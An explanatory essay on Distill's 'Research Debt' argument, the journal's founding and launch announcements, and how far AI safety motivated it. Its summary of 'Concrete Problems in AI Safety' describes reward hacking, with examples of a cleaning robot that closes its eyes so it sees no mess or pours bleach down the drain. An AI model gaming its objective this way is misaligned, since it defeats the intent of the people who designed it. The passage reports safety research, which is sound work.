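# Distill's research debt argument and its relation to AI safety

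## Machine learning and AI safety when Distill was planned

Distill was an online academic journal of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn a skill from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, formally launched it in March 2017, and it closed to new submissions in July 2021. Its founding essay argued that a field which explains its results badly accumulates "research debt", the work of explaining and digesting ideas that is left for later readers to do themselves. Olah also worked on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, including harm from future systems much more capable than today's. The journal's clear explanations of neural networks may therefore have been meant to serve safety, machine learning as a science, or both. The dates of the recorded reasons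 matter, because some were given in 2017 and others in retrospect.

### Trained networks that nobody could read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and, many layers later, outputs a score for each label, such as "dog" or "barbell". To train it, the programmer starts with random weights, runs the network on a labelled example, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, makes those changes, and repeats this over many examples. This process, rather than a person, determines the final weights, of which there are often millions.

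The builders can print every number on the list, but in 2016 they could not say which feature of a picture a given neuron responded to, or by what steps the network got from pixels to "barbell". In a 2021 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah described this as the puzzle that had drawn him into the field. People had failed to write programs for these tasks by hand. Training then produced a working program, and no one knew what was going on inside it. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he compared the situation to an alien organism with the same abilities landing on Earth, and said everybody would rush to study it.

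Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Many documents of the time call it transparency. A famous early example was DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev discovered at Google in 2015 and which Olah dropped his other projects to join. The researcher holds the network's weights fixed, rather than adjusting them as in training, and gradually alters an image until the neurons in a chosen layer fire strongly. Most of the resulting pictures were hallucinatory, with dog-like slugs in psychedelic colours, but applying the method to a single category could be informative. The network's picture of a barbell included arms, which meant that it recognised barbells partly by the arm of the person lifting them. Olah said in 2021 that he and his colleagues had not really understood at that stage what they had found.

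### How researchers earned credit

The barbell also illustrates a weakness of the benchmarks the field used to measure progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that yields a single score, such as the share of photographs a network labels correctly. If the test photographs show people lifting barbells, a network that relies on the arms will score well, and the score will not reveal that reliance. Benchmarks measure capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, rather than whether they do what people intend.

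Researchers' careers depended on benchmark scores, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human abilities. In Hubinger's account, researchers earned academic credit through conference papers, which reviewers judged on whether they set a new record on a benchmark or, more rarely, proved a theorem. These papers decided who got hired, promoted and tenured. Researchers made progress largely by trying many techniques and keeping what raised the score. Hubinger warned that this was his interpretation of Olah's views, and he wrote it three years after the period in question. Olah was not neutral either, because he had by then spent some years running a journal meant to change the system. Still, the account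 fits what Olah told Wiblin about computer science in general, which relies so much more on conferences than on journals that outsiders sometimes mistake a good publication record for a poor one.

The papers themselves circulated as PDF files, which can hold equations and still figures but not a diagram that the reader can operate. A fair number of researchers put their work on a preprint server and never submitted it to a conference at all. Those who did submit faced a noisy judge. Olah recalled a trial in which NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent some submissions through two separate review processes: a paper that one process had accepted had about an even chance with the other. (He added that this is less bad than it sounds, since the conference turns down more than half of what it receives.)

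A researcher who made a known result easy to understand had set no record and proved no theorem, and so had little to show under these rules. The rules were somewhat flexible, since Olah had no degree of any kind but held a research post at Google, and one university had encouraged him to apply for a professorship. He attributed this to most institutions caring more about impressive results than credentials. But he had produced research results as well as explanations, so his case doesn't show how much the explanations alone would have earned him.

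### Olah and Carter

Olah's route into the field was unusual. He was a first-year university student when Toronto police arrested a man he knew slightly from a community workshop and accused him of making bombs. Olah left university to help with the defence, and the court found the man innocent of all charges. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for people under 20 to pursue their own projects, and spent roughly the first year on 3D printers. He switched to machine learning after attending a seminar that Michael Nielsen ran in Toronto while writing a textbook on neural networks. Nielsen, who later became an adviser to Distill, treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. After a talk at Google, Jeff Dean took him on as an intern at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, which then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years and led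 to a permanent job.

Olah knew people who cared about AI safety early on, but the importance of this is easy to overstate. He was a friend of Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, and through Amodei he had dinner in 2012 or 2013 with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Karnofsky told him that the 3D printing project did not seem valuable but would be good practice. When Wiblin asked whether Karnofsky had also pointed him towards machine learning, Olah said no, and that he was excited about it separately because he could not stop wondering what was going on inside the networks. Asked about his work as of 2021, he gave both safety and curiosity as motives, and of the two he traced the curiosity back to the age of nineteen.

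Olah spent much of his time at Google Brain on a personal blog that explained ideas in machine learning with careful drawings. By March 2017 its articles had been read more than two million times, and some university courses used them as standard references. Most had taken him between 50 and 200 hours to write, although such writing scarcely counted as research by the usual standards. In 2021, Olah said that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining illustration with knowledge of machine learning, although he was not exceptional at either.

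Carter contributed interactive graphics. With Daniel Smilkov he made "A Neural Network Playground" (2016), a web page where visitors build a small network, train it, and watch the boundary it draws between two classes of points shift as the weights change. An online bibliography, the *‘data visualization’ directory*, lists it alongside one of Olah's 2014 blog essays. Olah argued in 2021 that such tools are useful in research as well as teaching. He thought scientists are drawn to summary statistics because these are easy to plot and compare. An average would have hidden details like the barbell's arms. Olah thought that people who can explore the data interactively end up working with it differently.

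### AI safety as a research subject

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (June 2016) tried to turn a subject best known from arguments about superintelligent machines into a list of experiments that machine learning researchers could run. Amodei, by then also at Google Brain, and Olah shared equal credit. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. In the acknowledgements, the six thank Karnofsky, among others, and the Google Brain team for encouraging publication.

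The subject was contentious at the time. In August that year, Conn (2016) introduced an interview with Amodei about the paper, *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, by recalling that she had watched four White House symposia on AI over the summer and had kept hearing researchers insist that talks should deal only with short-term issues. Amodei and colleagues took a middle position. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation, but they also expected the problems to become more important as systems became more capable and autonomous.

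"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the process goes wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its way, which is a *negative side effect*. The designer could penalise change, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the room and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. The penalty could instead compare the future with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but this fails in some cases, since doing nothing while carrying a heavy box is not harmless. In *reward hacking*, the system meets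 the objective as written but defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because bleach normally goes with clean floors, can pour it down the drain.

A designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, a problem called *scalable oversight*. The designer of a cleaning robot wants to know how happy the user would be after hours of inspecting the office, but training may allow only a glance for visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments in which a learning system sees its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts and has to do nearly as well as if it saw every one. They noted that progress on this problem would probably be useful for reinforcement learning (training by reward) even apart from safety. The same research could thus advance both safety and capabilities, which they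 did not present as a drawback.

The remaining two problems arise even when the objective is correct. *Safe exploration* concerns learning by trial and error when errors can be harmful, as when a robot experiments with a wet mop and an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* concerns a system that is trained on one kind of data and used on another. For example, a robot trained on factory floors may confidently bring harsh chemicals into an office. The aim is a system that often performs well on the new data and detects when it is performing badly.

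"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats transparency as one of six neighbouring topics, along with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, rather than as one of its five main problems. The topic appears near the end, in a section on related efforts, as a one-line question about how people can understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing, with four references. One of the four is the DeepDream article and another is a post from Olah's blog, "Visualizing Representations", so by mid-2016 a safety paper was already citing his expository writing as transparency research. Amodei and colleagues called the neighbouring topics urgent and promising and expected them to overlap with their own, but they did not build on the overlap. None of their ten suggestions against reward hacking involves interpreting what a trained network has learned. Where the main text uses the word "transparency",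 it means that an onlooker can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, or that an agent has an incentive to be open with its overseer.

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He listed the same five problems, called them minor at the time but important for future systems, and did not mention transparency. Because he co-authored the paper, we know that one of Distill's founders was working on safety before the journal's first article came out. This doesn't show why he wanted a journal, since neither the paper nor the announcement mentions explanation as a remedy for anything, or a new place to publish. The five problems were still in use in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* called them a commonly cited taxonomy, tested three of them against real-world cases, and looked for aspects of those cases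 that such frameworks miss.

### The first articles

Olah later said that his doubts about the worth of explaining other people's discoveries came to a head in about the spring of 2016. That was shortly before the safety paper came out, but he did not connect the two. By the autumn he and Carter, both at Google Brain, were publishing articles under the name Distill. Kent Anderson, who examined the journal critically in 2018 for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, found that its first paper was dated September 2016 and labelled Volume 1, Issue 9, because the issue number followed the month. He also counted four papers in the last three months of that year, which is hard to reconcile with his September date for the first of them. Either way, Distill had published several articles by the time Google, OpenAI and Nielsen all announced it on the same day in March 2017.

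## The research debt argument, step by step

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a research subject to climbing a mountain. Newcomers struggle up through everything earlier researchers left behind, and those who reach the top add a few stones, which makes the climb a little longer for the next person. The main example is mathematics, which now has so many steep peaks that nobody could climb them all in a lifetime. People tend to treat the climb as a rite of passage and its length as a sign of how much the subject has achieved. Olah and Carter counted the climb as debt because they thought outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make it massively easier, like staircases cut into the rock. Olah wrote most of the essay, which is dated 22 March 2017, and Carter illustrated it.

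"Research Debt" takes the word "debt" from programmers and managers. Programmers speak of technical debt when they write software in a way that is quick at first but causes trouble later. Managers speak of institutional debt when an organisation grows fast and bad practices creep in. Both kinds of debt build up easily and are hard to get rid of.

The essay argues informally from four premises. First, much of a subject's difficulty comes from the state researchers have left it in. Second, every reader has to work through that difficulty separately, so in a large field readers together spend far more effort than the author would have spent on a clear explanation. Third, removing the difficulty takes the same deep understanding as original research. Fourth, the people who could do this work, and would like to, have no career in which to do it. Olah and Carter concluded that a healthy research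 community needs research distillers, who rework existing ideas so that others can understand and think with them more easily, and must treat their work as a real contribution to research.

### Four forms of debt

Olah and Carter listed four forms of research debt. *Poor exposition* means nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so each reader has to struggle to understand it. *Undigested ideas* are still in the rough form in which someone first had them. Most ideas start out this way and become much easier once people find the right analogies, language and ways of thinking. *Bad abstractions and notation* result when a field gets stuck with its earliest formalism. For instance, an object that gains electrons counts as negatively charged because scientists fixed the convention before anyone knew about electrons. Olah and Carter also sided with Michael Hartl, who argues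 in his *Tau Manifesto* that 2π would have been a better choice of circle constant than π.

*Noise* is the large number of papers competing for attention. Most are poorly explained, so a researcher who wants only a one-sentence summary of a paper has to work hard to get it. Authors try to attract everyone's attention because that is the simplest way to reach the few people who need their work, and institutions reward them for publishing a lot. Olah and Carter thought that experts experience research debt mainly as noise.

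These problems need different remedies. A single good article can fix poor exposition, but better notation helps only if the field adopts it, which is why physicists still define the electron's charge as negative. An explanatory article adds to the noise unless it lets readers skip some of the papers it explains. Olah and Carter offered distillation as the opposite of research debt in general and did not discuss these differences.

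"Research Debt" argues that the problem goes beyond bad writing. Some researchers understand an idea far better than any published explanation conveys it, and they often keep their better version to themselves because no journal would publish it. A field can therefore have research debt even when several of its members understand its ideas well.

### Interpretive labor

Olah and Carter borrowed the term "interpretive labor" from anthropology to explain how the debt builds up. Graeber (2012), in *Dead zones of the imagination*, used it for the continual work of imagining someone else's point of view. He argued that people who can rely on the threat of force do not need to understand those they command, so this work falls to the powerless. His example was American television comedies of the 1950s, in which men joked that women were impossible to understand, while the women never seemed to have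 trouble understanding the men. Women without an income of their own had little choice but to work out what their husbands were thinking.

Olah and Carter cited Graeber's later book on bureaucracy, *The Utopia of Rules*, and a blog post in which Elizabeth Van Nostrand had adapted the term to everyday conversation. In *Interpretive Labor* (2015), Van Nostrand also counted the effort speakers make to change what they would naturally say so that listeners can follow more easily. Her examples include newcomers learning a field's jargon, experts slowing down to explain it, and comments in computer code. She agreed with Graeber that people of lower status mostly do this work for people of higher status, giving the example of a programmer who insists that his code documents itself.

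Olah and Carter, who thanked Van Nostrand for comments on their essay, kept her two-sided definition but left out status. They described a trade-off between the energy put into explaining an idea and the energy put into understanding it. At the extremes, an explainer either takes such pains that the audience never realises the idea could have been difficult, or does the minimum and leaves the audience to struggle. Research debt is the total interpretive labor missing from a field.

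Olah and Carter left out status and counted everyone's hours equally. This made the idea easier to put into numbers, but it also hid whose time is lost. Students and newcomers read a great deal and have not yet written much, so the hours that an established author saves by writing carelessly come largely out of the time of people with less standing.

In 2018, Van Nostrand added a correction to her post that also applies to research. She had not distinguished cases where interpretation is all that's needed, as with an unfamiliar accent, from cases where a problem remains even after the listener has understood correctly. Better explanation likewise can't remove all the difficulty of research papers, because some results are wrong and some ideas are hard in any form. Olah and Carter gave no way to tell how much of the difficulty is research debt.

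### What a growing field costs its members

If a speaker spends an hour to save one listener an hour, the total time spent stays the same. With more listeners, explaining takes the same effort, but each listener must make a separate effort to understand. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, and he and Carter calculated that saving each of them one second would save humanity 30 hours (more precisely, 27.8 hours for 100,000 readers). Most posts took him 50 to 200 hours, so a post had to save each reader about two to seven seconds to make up for the time he spent. These calculations assume that scattered seconds are worth as much as a block of working hours, and that each reader would otherwise have learned the idea in a harder way rather than not at all.

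In research, authors and readers are the same people. Suppose that each of N researchers writes up one idea and reads everyone else's. Let *a* be the hours that a researcher spends on explaining an idea, and *b* the hours that each colleague then needs to understand it. Each researcher pays

a + b(N − 1)

hours. In a footnote, Olah and Carter gave this in the looser form O(a + bN), which means only that the cost grows no faster than in proportion to a + bN. More hours of explaining (a larger *a*) should mean fewer hours of understanding (a smaller *b*). The explaining is a fixed cost, however, while the cost of understanding rises with every new member of the field.

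"Research Debt" notes that the idea resembles one in Brooks (1975), *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects. Brooks explained why adding people to a late project can make it later. Each new worker needs training, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. But if each part of the task must also be coordinated separately with every other part, that effort grows as n(n − 1)/2, so four workers need six times as much pairwise communication as two. The total amount of reading in a research field grows in the same way. If n researchers all read each other's work, there are n(n − 1) readings, twice Brooks's number because both members of each pair have to read.

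In an example with invented numbers, researchers in a field write hastily, spending 10 hours on each paper, and each colleague needs 2 hours to understand it. If the researchers spent 50 hours on each paper instead, each colleague would need only 1 hour.

| | Hasty writing (a = 10, b = 2) | Careful writing (a = 50, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per researcher, field of 20 | 48 | 69 |
| Hours per researcher, field of 41 | 90 | 90 |
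| Hours per researcher, field of 100 | 208 | 149 |
| Largest field if each has 500 hours a year | 246 people | 451 people |

In a small field, careful writing takes more time than it saves. The two styles break even at 41 people, and in larger fields careful writing takes less time overall. The last row corresponds to Olah and Carter's claim that the balance between explaining and understanding controls how large a field can be before its members can no longer follow one another. When the effort becomes too great, people narrow their interests, which Olah and Carter called a defence mechanism. In their view, the debt then piles up, researchers find it harder to build on each other's work, and the field fragments.

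### Why nobody pays it off

The same numbers show why researchers might keep writing hastily even when they would all gain from stopping, though Olah and Carter did not do this calculation. In the field of 246 people where everyone writes hastily, each person spends 500 hours a year. If one author starts writing carefully, she spends 40 more hours and saves each of her 245 colleagues an hour, so the field gains a net 205 hours. But she still has to read 245 hasty papers, and her own total rises to 540 hours.

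If all 246 people switched to careful writing, each would spend 295 hours. But any one of them could then cut her total to 255 by writing hastily again and leaving the others to struggle with her paper. Each researcher does best by writing hastily whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone wrote carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and urging people to write better does not change the incentives that produce it.

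Olah and Carter reached a similar diagnosis from experience. They first considered whether researchers have reasons to be obscure. An author may want to make the work look difficult, to hide that it is uninteresting or that nobody can reproduce it, or to keep competitors from catching up. Olah and Carter accepted that such motives exist, but most good researchers they knew did not seem much moved by them. (The essay includes a note that other fields may differ, or that its author may not be cynical enough.) They also rejected the idea that researchers dislike explaining results. Many people want to do it, they wrote, but a researcher who stops pursuing new results to explain old ones gives up too much.

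Would-be distillers therefore lack a career path, places to learn, and role models. Informal support exists, and Olah said he had benefited from it a great deal, but it is unreliable and few people know about it, so nobody can plan a career around it. Olah and Carter think the underlying problem is that other researchers do not regard distillation as a research contribution.

Olah and Carter accepted that new ideas naturally begin in research debt, like early prototypes in engineering, but they objected to researchers publishing an idea at that stage and then abandoning it. The problem gets worse as readers grow so used to mediocre explanations that they assume no one can do better. They then treat an excellent explanation as a miracle instead of asking how to get more of them.

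### Why distillation takes a researcher

A university could try to avoid the dilemma by hiring someone to explain everybody's results. Olah and Carter thought this would fail because distillation changes an idea instead of polishing it. They described an idea's abstractions, notation and pictures as its user interface. A better interface helps newcomers understand the idea and helps experts think, since part of thinking is a conversation with oneself. Researchers who cannot explain an idea well often do not understand it as well as they could.

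Olah and Carter's references include Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which gives examples of what such a change involves. The derivative of a function can be thought of as the slope of a line touching its graph, an instantaneous speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or how the graph looks under a more and more powerful microscope. Thurston remembered absorbing each of these ways of thinking as something new, and then spending a good deal of effort reconciling it with the others. He complained that the differences between them start to disappear once mathematicians translate them into formal definitions.

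Thurston's essay also gives a milder example, the word "manifold", which replaced a long statement about coordinates and ten determinants, at least one of which must not be zero. Thurston was not sure that such names had given experts any new insight, but they made insights much easier to pass on. So distillation can advance understanding at the frontier, as Olah and Carter claimed, but sometimes it mainly helps those who come later.

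If distillation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, a single textbook author cannot do it for a whole field, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea from scratch. A field also cannot hand it over to less skilled non-experts. Olah and Carter concluded that some researchers have to do it themselves. They proposed the "Distill Ecosystem", which included the journal and a prize for outstanding distillation. They admitted that it still lacked reliable jobs and places to learn the skills. By the time the journal's editors closed it in 2021, they had come to doubt this remedy.

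Lucy Keer (2017), who had left physics after a doctorate, agreed in *Research debt, double distilled* that people who are truly excellent at explaining research are probably rare. But she thought existing explanations were so poor that it would be very easy to write better ones, and that anyone with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic could help by tidying them up and putting them online. Her objection affects the third premise of the argument. Even if digesting an idea takes an expert, a non-expert may be able to improve a good deal of poor exposition in a weekend.

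### How well the argument holds up

Olah and Carter supported their argument with their own experience and one calculation about Olah's blog. They did not measure research debt in any field. Nor did they estimate how many hours researchers lose to bad explanations, or how many hours an author would need to spend to prevent that loss.

The calculation also assumes that every researcher reads everyone else's work, which doesn't happen in a field of any size. Suppose instead that each person reads 30 papers a year however large the field is, so that the average paper has 30 readers. With the numbers used above, writing the average paper carefully takes 40 extra hours and saves readers only 30, so it isn't worthwhile. For a paper with a thousand readers, it saves a thousand hours. This supports having someone explain the few ideas that many people need, as Olah's blog does, which is a narrower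 conclusion than the image of a mountain of debt suggests. There is still an argument for having some specialised distillers, but the case for every researcher writing every paper more carefully is much weaker.

Thurston's account of his own career is the closest thing to a test of the research debt argument on a whole field. He began in the theory of foliations, a branch of geometry, where he quickly proved several dramatic theorems. He wrote them up in the conventional style of the time, which relied on readers sharing his background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it, although Thurston believed many interesting and approachable questions remained.

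Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces and their connection with hyperbolic geometry, he deliberately changed his approach and concentrated on explaining definitions and ways of thinking. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. One typical response was that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that a seminar had needed three weeks to work out the details of a single section. Still, many mathematicians gained a working understanding of the subject, and it thrived.

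The contrast between the two fields is what one would expect if Olah and Carter are right, but the fields differed in more than how well they were explained. Thurston blamed the emptying of foliation theory partly on the barrier his papers created and partly on credit, since mathematicians wanted theorems of their own to prove and he was proving them all. In the later subject he was slow to publish proofs, which left theorems for others. A perfectly clear account of everything he knew about foliations might have emptied the field just as fast. He thought he had not maximised his own credit by working this way, but said he had been in a position not to feel much need for more, which is true of few young researchers.

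Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article on rigour in mathematics had provoked Thurston's essay, were not convinced. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they wrote that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. They granted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, and suggested that his analysis might apply better to other sciences, which have less effective ways of checking that a result is reliable.

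There are controlled experiments on academic writing, though they test smaller changes than distillation. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, collected 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand and had two professional editors rework each one, mainly its title, abstract and introduction. One editor improved the structure and the other polished the sentences, and together they spent about six hours on each paper. The students checked that the editors had not changed their meaning. Eighteen writing experts and 30 economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited, and never saw both versions of the same paper. Nobody told the economists that the study was about writing, and only six guessed.

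The writing experts rated the edited versions 1.22 points higher (0.6 standard deviations) on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists, who judged academic quality, rated them 0.4 points higher (0.2 standard deviations). They put their chance of accepting a paper for a conference at about 59% for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. They also thought an edited paper was 4.1 points more likely to appear in a good journal. Their chance of rejecting it without review was about 5 points lower, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out luck.

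Feld and colleagues also compared papers that were poorly written to begin with against the rest. The writing experts saw a clearly larger improvement in the poorly written papers. The economists' ratings differed in the same direction, but for overall quality and conference acceptance, chance could easily explain the gap between the groups.

This is decent evidence that clearer writing changes how experts judge a paper. But the economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, so the study measured a hurried referee's impression rather than *b*, the time a colleague needs to understand the idea. Lines and Ross also worked for the consultancy that did the editing. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2024.

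The results count partly against Olah and Carter. In the worked example, an author who writes more clearly gets nothing in return, but six hours of editing by someone else gave the New Zealand students a better chance at a conference. A modest improvement in clarity may therefore benefit an author. The editors also had no training in economics, which supports Keer's view that non-experts can do part of the work. But each of these papers reported its author's own research, and the clearer writing helped referees appreciate it. A distiller who explains somebody else's theorem has no new result to show referees, so the experiment doesn't address the central complaint about careers.

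Freeling and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring understanding. According to Feld and colleagues, Freeling's team improved the writing of abstracts in health sciences, physics and politics, and found that undergraduates understood the new versions better and were more confident that they had understood. The result supports the assumption that more work by the writer means less work for the reader, though the study tested undergraduates reading abstracts, not researchers reading papers.

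In an older experiment, however, Armstrong (1980) altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and expert judges appeared to think less of the clearer versions. If this were generally true, authors would have good reason to write obscurely, and Olah and Carter would have been wrong to play down such motives. Feld and colleagues trusted their own result more because they used 30 whole papers and professional editors, and because attitudes to plain language had changed since 1980. Armstrong's four papers are too few to settle the matter, and he edited them himself.

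### Olah's own account of the idea

Two days before the date on the essay, Olah described where the idea of research debt came from. He thought he was best at explaining and digesting other people's discoveries, but in a field called research, he found it hard not to see that as secondary. When these doubts came to a head, he worried that by focusing on exposition he was failing to do the best work he could. His work often felt illegitimate to him. He tried to set that feeling aside but couldn't, so he kept justifying his work in his head, and research debt was his justification. When he talked to others who did similar work, he found that he was not alone in having these insecurities or feeling pressure to do something else.

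Keer's reaction was similar. After finishing her thesis, she used to tell people that she loved physics but was bad at research, and she recognised research distillation as something close to what she had wanted to do instead. She admitted that her enthusiasm was mostly self-interest. Both of them had reason to overestimate the debt, so their testimony that it is large deserves less weight, though the argument could still be sound.

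Olah and Carter never mention AI safety in *Research Debt*, nor does Olah in his personal account. The harms they attribute to research debt are harms to science, such as wasted effort and fragmented fields. They thank 26 people for comments, including OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, but do not connect the essay with OpenAI's aims.

Research debt also differs from the ignorance that interpretability researchers were trying to remedy. In the essay's typical case, somebody has had an idea and the rest of the field struggles to understand it. But nobody had ever known what the individual neurons in a trained network were doing, so even perfect exposition of existing papers would have left the question open. Still, if explaining something well forces people to understand it better, researchers who set out to explain networks clearly may discover more about how they work,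 which may help people keep such systems under control. Olah and Carter argued in the essay that explanation and understanding largely go hand in hand. The essay did not discuss control, although the journal's About page included a sentence on controlling machine learning safely.

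## The reasons given at the launch in March 2017

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and the start-up investor Y Combinator announced Distill on their websites on 20 March 2017, and Olah explained the journal on his blog the same day. None of these five texts mentions AI safety, but Distill wrote on its About page that people need to understand machine learning techniques in order to control them safely. Whether safety was among the reasons given at the launch therefore depends on when somebody wrote that sentence and what they meant by it.

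### The announcements

Google's post, *Distill* (2017), by Carter and Olah, starts from the idea that science is about human understanding as well as new results. Scientists need notations, analogies, pictures and explanations, and Carter and Olah saw these as more than a side project. Web pages could by then include diagrams that readers operate, such as the one Carter and Olah made in 2016 for the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory. But no machine learning conference or journal was dedicated to such work, partly because the existing ones had other priorities and could not publish interactive diagrams. Work without a venue often did not count as a real academic contribution, so the people who did it missed out on the support academics normally get. Carter and Olah proposed a journal, prizes, and tools for making interactive articles.

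They wanted researchers to understand machine learning better and to get credit for helping others understand it. They did not discuss what anyone outside the field would gain.

OpenAI's post, also called *Distill* (2017), has only three short paragraphs. In it, Greg Brockman and Andrej Karpathy described a journal for "excellent communication of machine learning results", whether new or already known. They gave three example articles. One covers t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions as a flat map, which can change a good deal depending on the settings. Another explains the checkerboard patterns that appear in images made by neural networks. The third lets readers look inside a network that generates handwriting. This is effectively interpretability work, though Brockman and Karpathy presented it simply as good explanation. OpenAI was founded to develop AI for the benefit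 of humanity, so its omission of safety is more surprising than Google's, though a three-paragraph post has little room for a theory of why explanation matters.

DeepMind's researchers gave a reason that had more to do with AI capabilities. In *Distill* (2017), Mohamed and King wrote that clear communication helps advance the state of the art by letting researchers share, discuss and build on new findings. They placed Distill in a long line of ways to spread results, from journals and code repositories to posters, videos and podcasts, and praised people who take the time to "remove the mystery" from obscure results. They did not discuss whether faster progress would make AI safer or more dangerous.

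Michael Nielsen, then a research fellow at Y Combinator's research arm, had the most ambitious view of what an article could be. In *Distill* (2017), he complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s. He thought "readers" was no longer an adequate word for people who could work with a machine learning model on the page. They would change the model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once, and so build their understanding much faster than they could from print. He suggested that people might one day do exploratory research inside an article. This goes beyond repaying research debt, since a reader who experiments on a model may learn something its makers did not know.

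Nielsen ended by saying that he had left out many of the ideas about Distill that most excited him, especially its connections "to intelligence augmentation, and to humane AI". He did not explain either phrase. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), which he and Carter published in Distill that December, makes the first one clearer. It opens with the question of what computers are for, and proposes interfaces that give people new tools for reasoning by letting them work with a model's internal representations. "Humane AI" may therefore mean AI that extends people's thinking instead of replacing it. But to someone worried about dangerous systems, it could also mean AI that treats people well. The mention of intelligence augmentation slightly favours the first meaning, though two undefined words are weak evidence for either. Nielsen's remark is better evidence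 that the launch posts leave out some of their writers' reasons.

Olah was more personal on his own blog. Besides his worry that explaining other people's discoveries was not real research, he gave two practical reasons for leaving the blog. One was collaboration, because the owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit and a company's blog excludes outsiders. Distill would list every author and affiliation at the top of the article, as a traditional paper does.

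The other reason was that the success of Olah's blog had made him uncomfortable writing it. He felt that every post had to match the quality of the earlier ones, and that using the deep learning community's attention for other topics he cared about would be a kind of abuse. He mentioned his strong feelings about animal welfare and the events that had led him to leave university. He did not mention AI safety, as a reason for Distill or as one of the topics he had been holding back. This could mean that safety had little to do with the journal. Or he may have kept his causes out of his writing on deep learning on principle, but he can't have applied that principle strictly to safety, because he had announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on Google's research blog nine months earlier.

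### The About page

The About page, headed *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives five reasons for the journal, four of which largely match the announcements. The web can convey ways of thinking that a PDF can't. New notations, visualisations and mental models lead to discoveries. Researchers who build things that don't fit into a PDF deserve credit without having to write a "proxy paper" around them. Authors who rush to meet conference deadlines leave their readers with research debt.

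The third reason on the page is headed "Machine learning needs more transparency". Distill predicted that machine learning would fundamentally change how humans and computers interact. It said it was therefore important to make the techniques transparent, "so we can understand and safely control how they work", and that Distill would provide a platform for illustrating these ideas vividly.

| Document | Reasons given for Distill | Mention of safety |
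|---|---|---|
| Google post (Carter and Olah) | Human understanding is part of science, and interactive explanations had no venue | None |
| OpenAI post (Brockman and Karpathy) | Excellent communication of new or existing results | None |
| DeepMind post (Mohamed and King) | Clear communication helps researchers build on findings and advance the state of the art | None |
| Y Combinator post (Nielsen) | An interactive medium lets people explore models directly | None, though it mentions "humane AI" |
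| Personal blog post (Olah) | Recognition for people who explain research, easier collaboration, distance from his own blog | None |
| About page (Distill) | A modern medium, new ways of thinking, transparency, credit for unusual work, clear writing | "Safely control", under transparency |

The transparency passage is about "techniques", and this word makes research debt and interpretability hard to tell apart. Researchers already knew the techniques they used to build and train networks, and a clear article could teach those techniques to everyone else. But the article would not reveal what a particular trained network had learned.

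Distill illustrated the passage with the handwriting network. Readers can feed it examples and watch its activations (the outputs of individual neurons) in real time. The passage is about techniques, but the illustration shows the inside of one trained model. Anyone who wants to control a system safely will probably need to know about both the technique and the model.

The passage also leaves out most of the steps between a well-illustrated article and a safely controlled system. Researchers would have to develop methods for seeing inside networks, the methods would have to work on the systems people use, and whoever ran those systems would have to act on the findings. A journal could help with the first step by publishing the methods and rewarding the people who invent them.

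### When Distill wrote the sentence

The date of the passage is uncertain. The page now describes Distill as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021 and is on "indefinite hiatus", so somebody edited it after the journal closed. That person or an earlier editor could also have changed the reasons.

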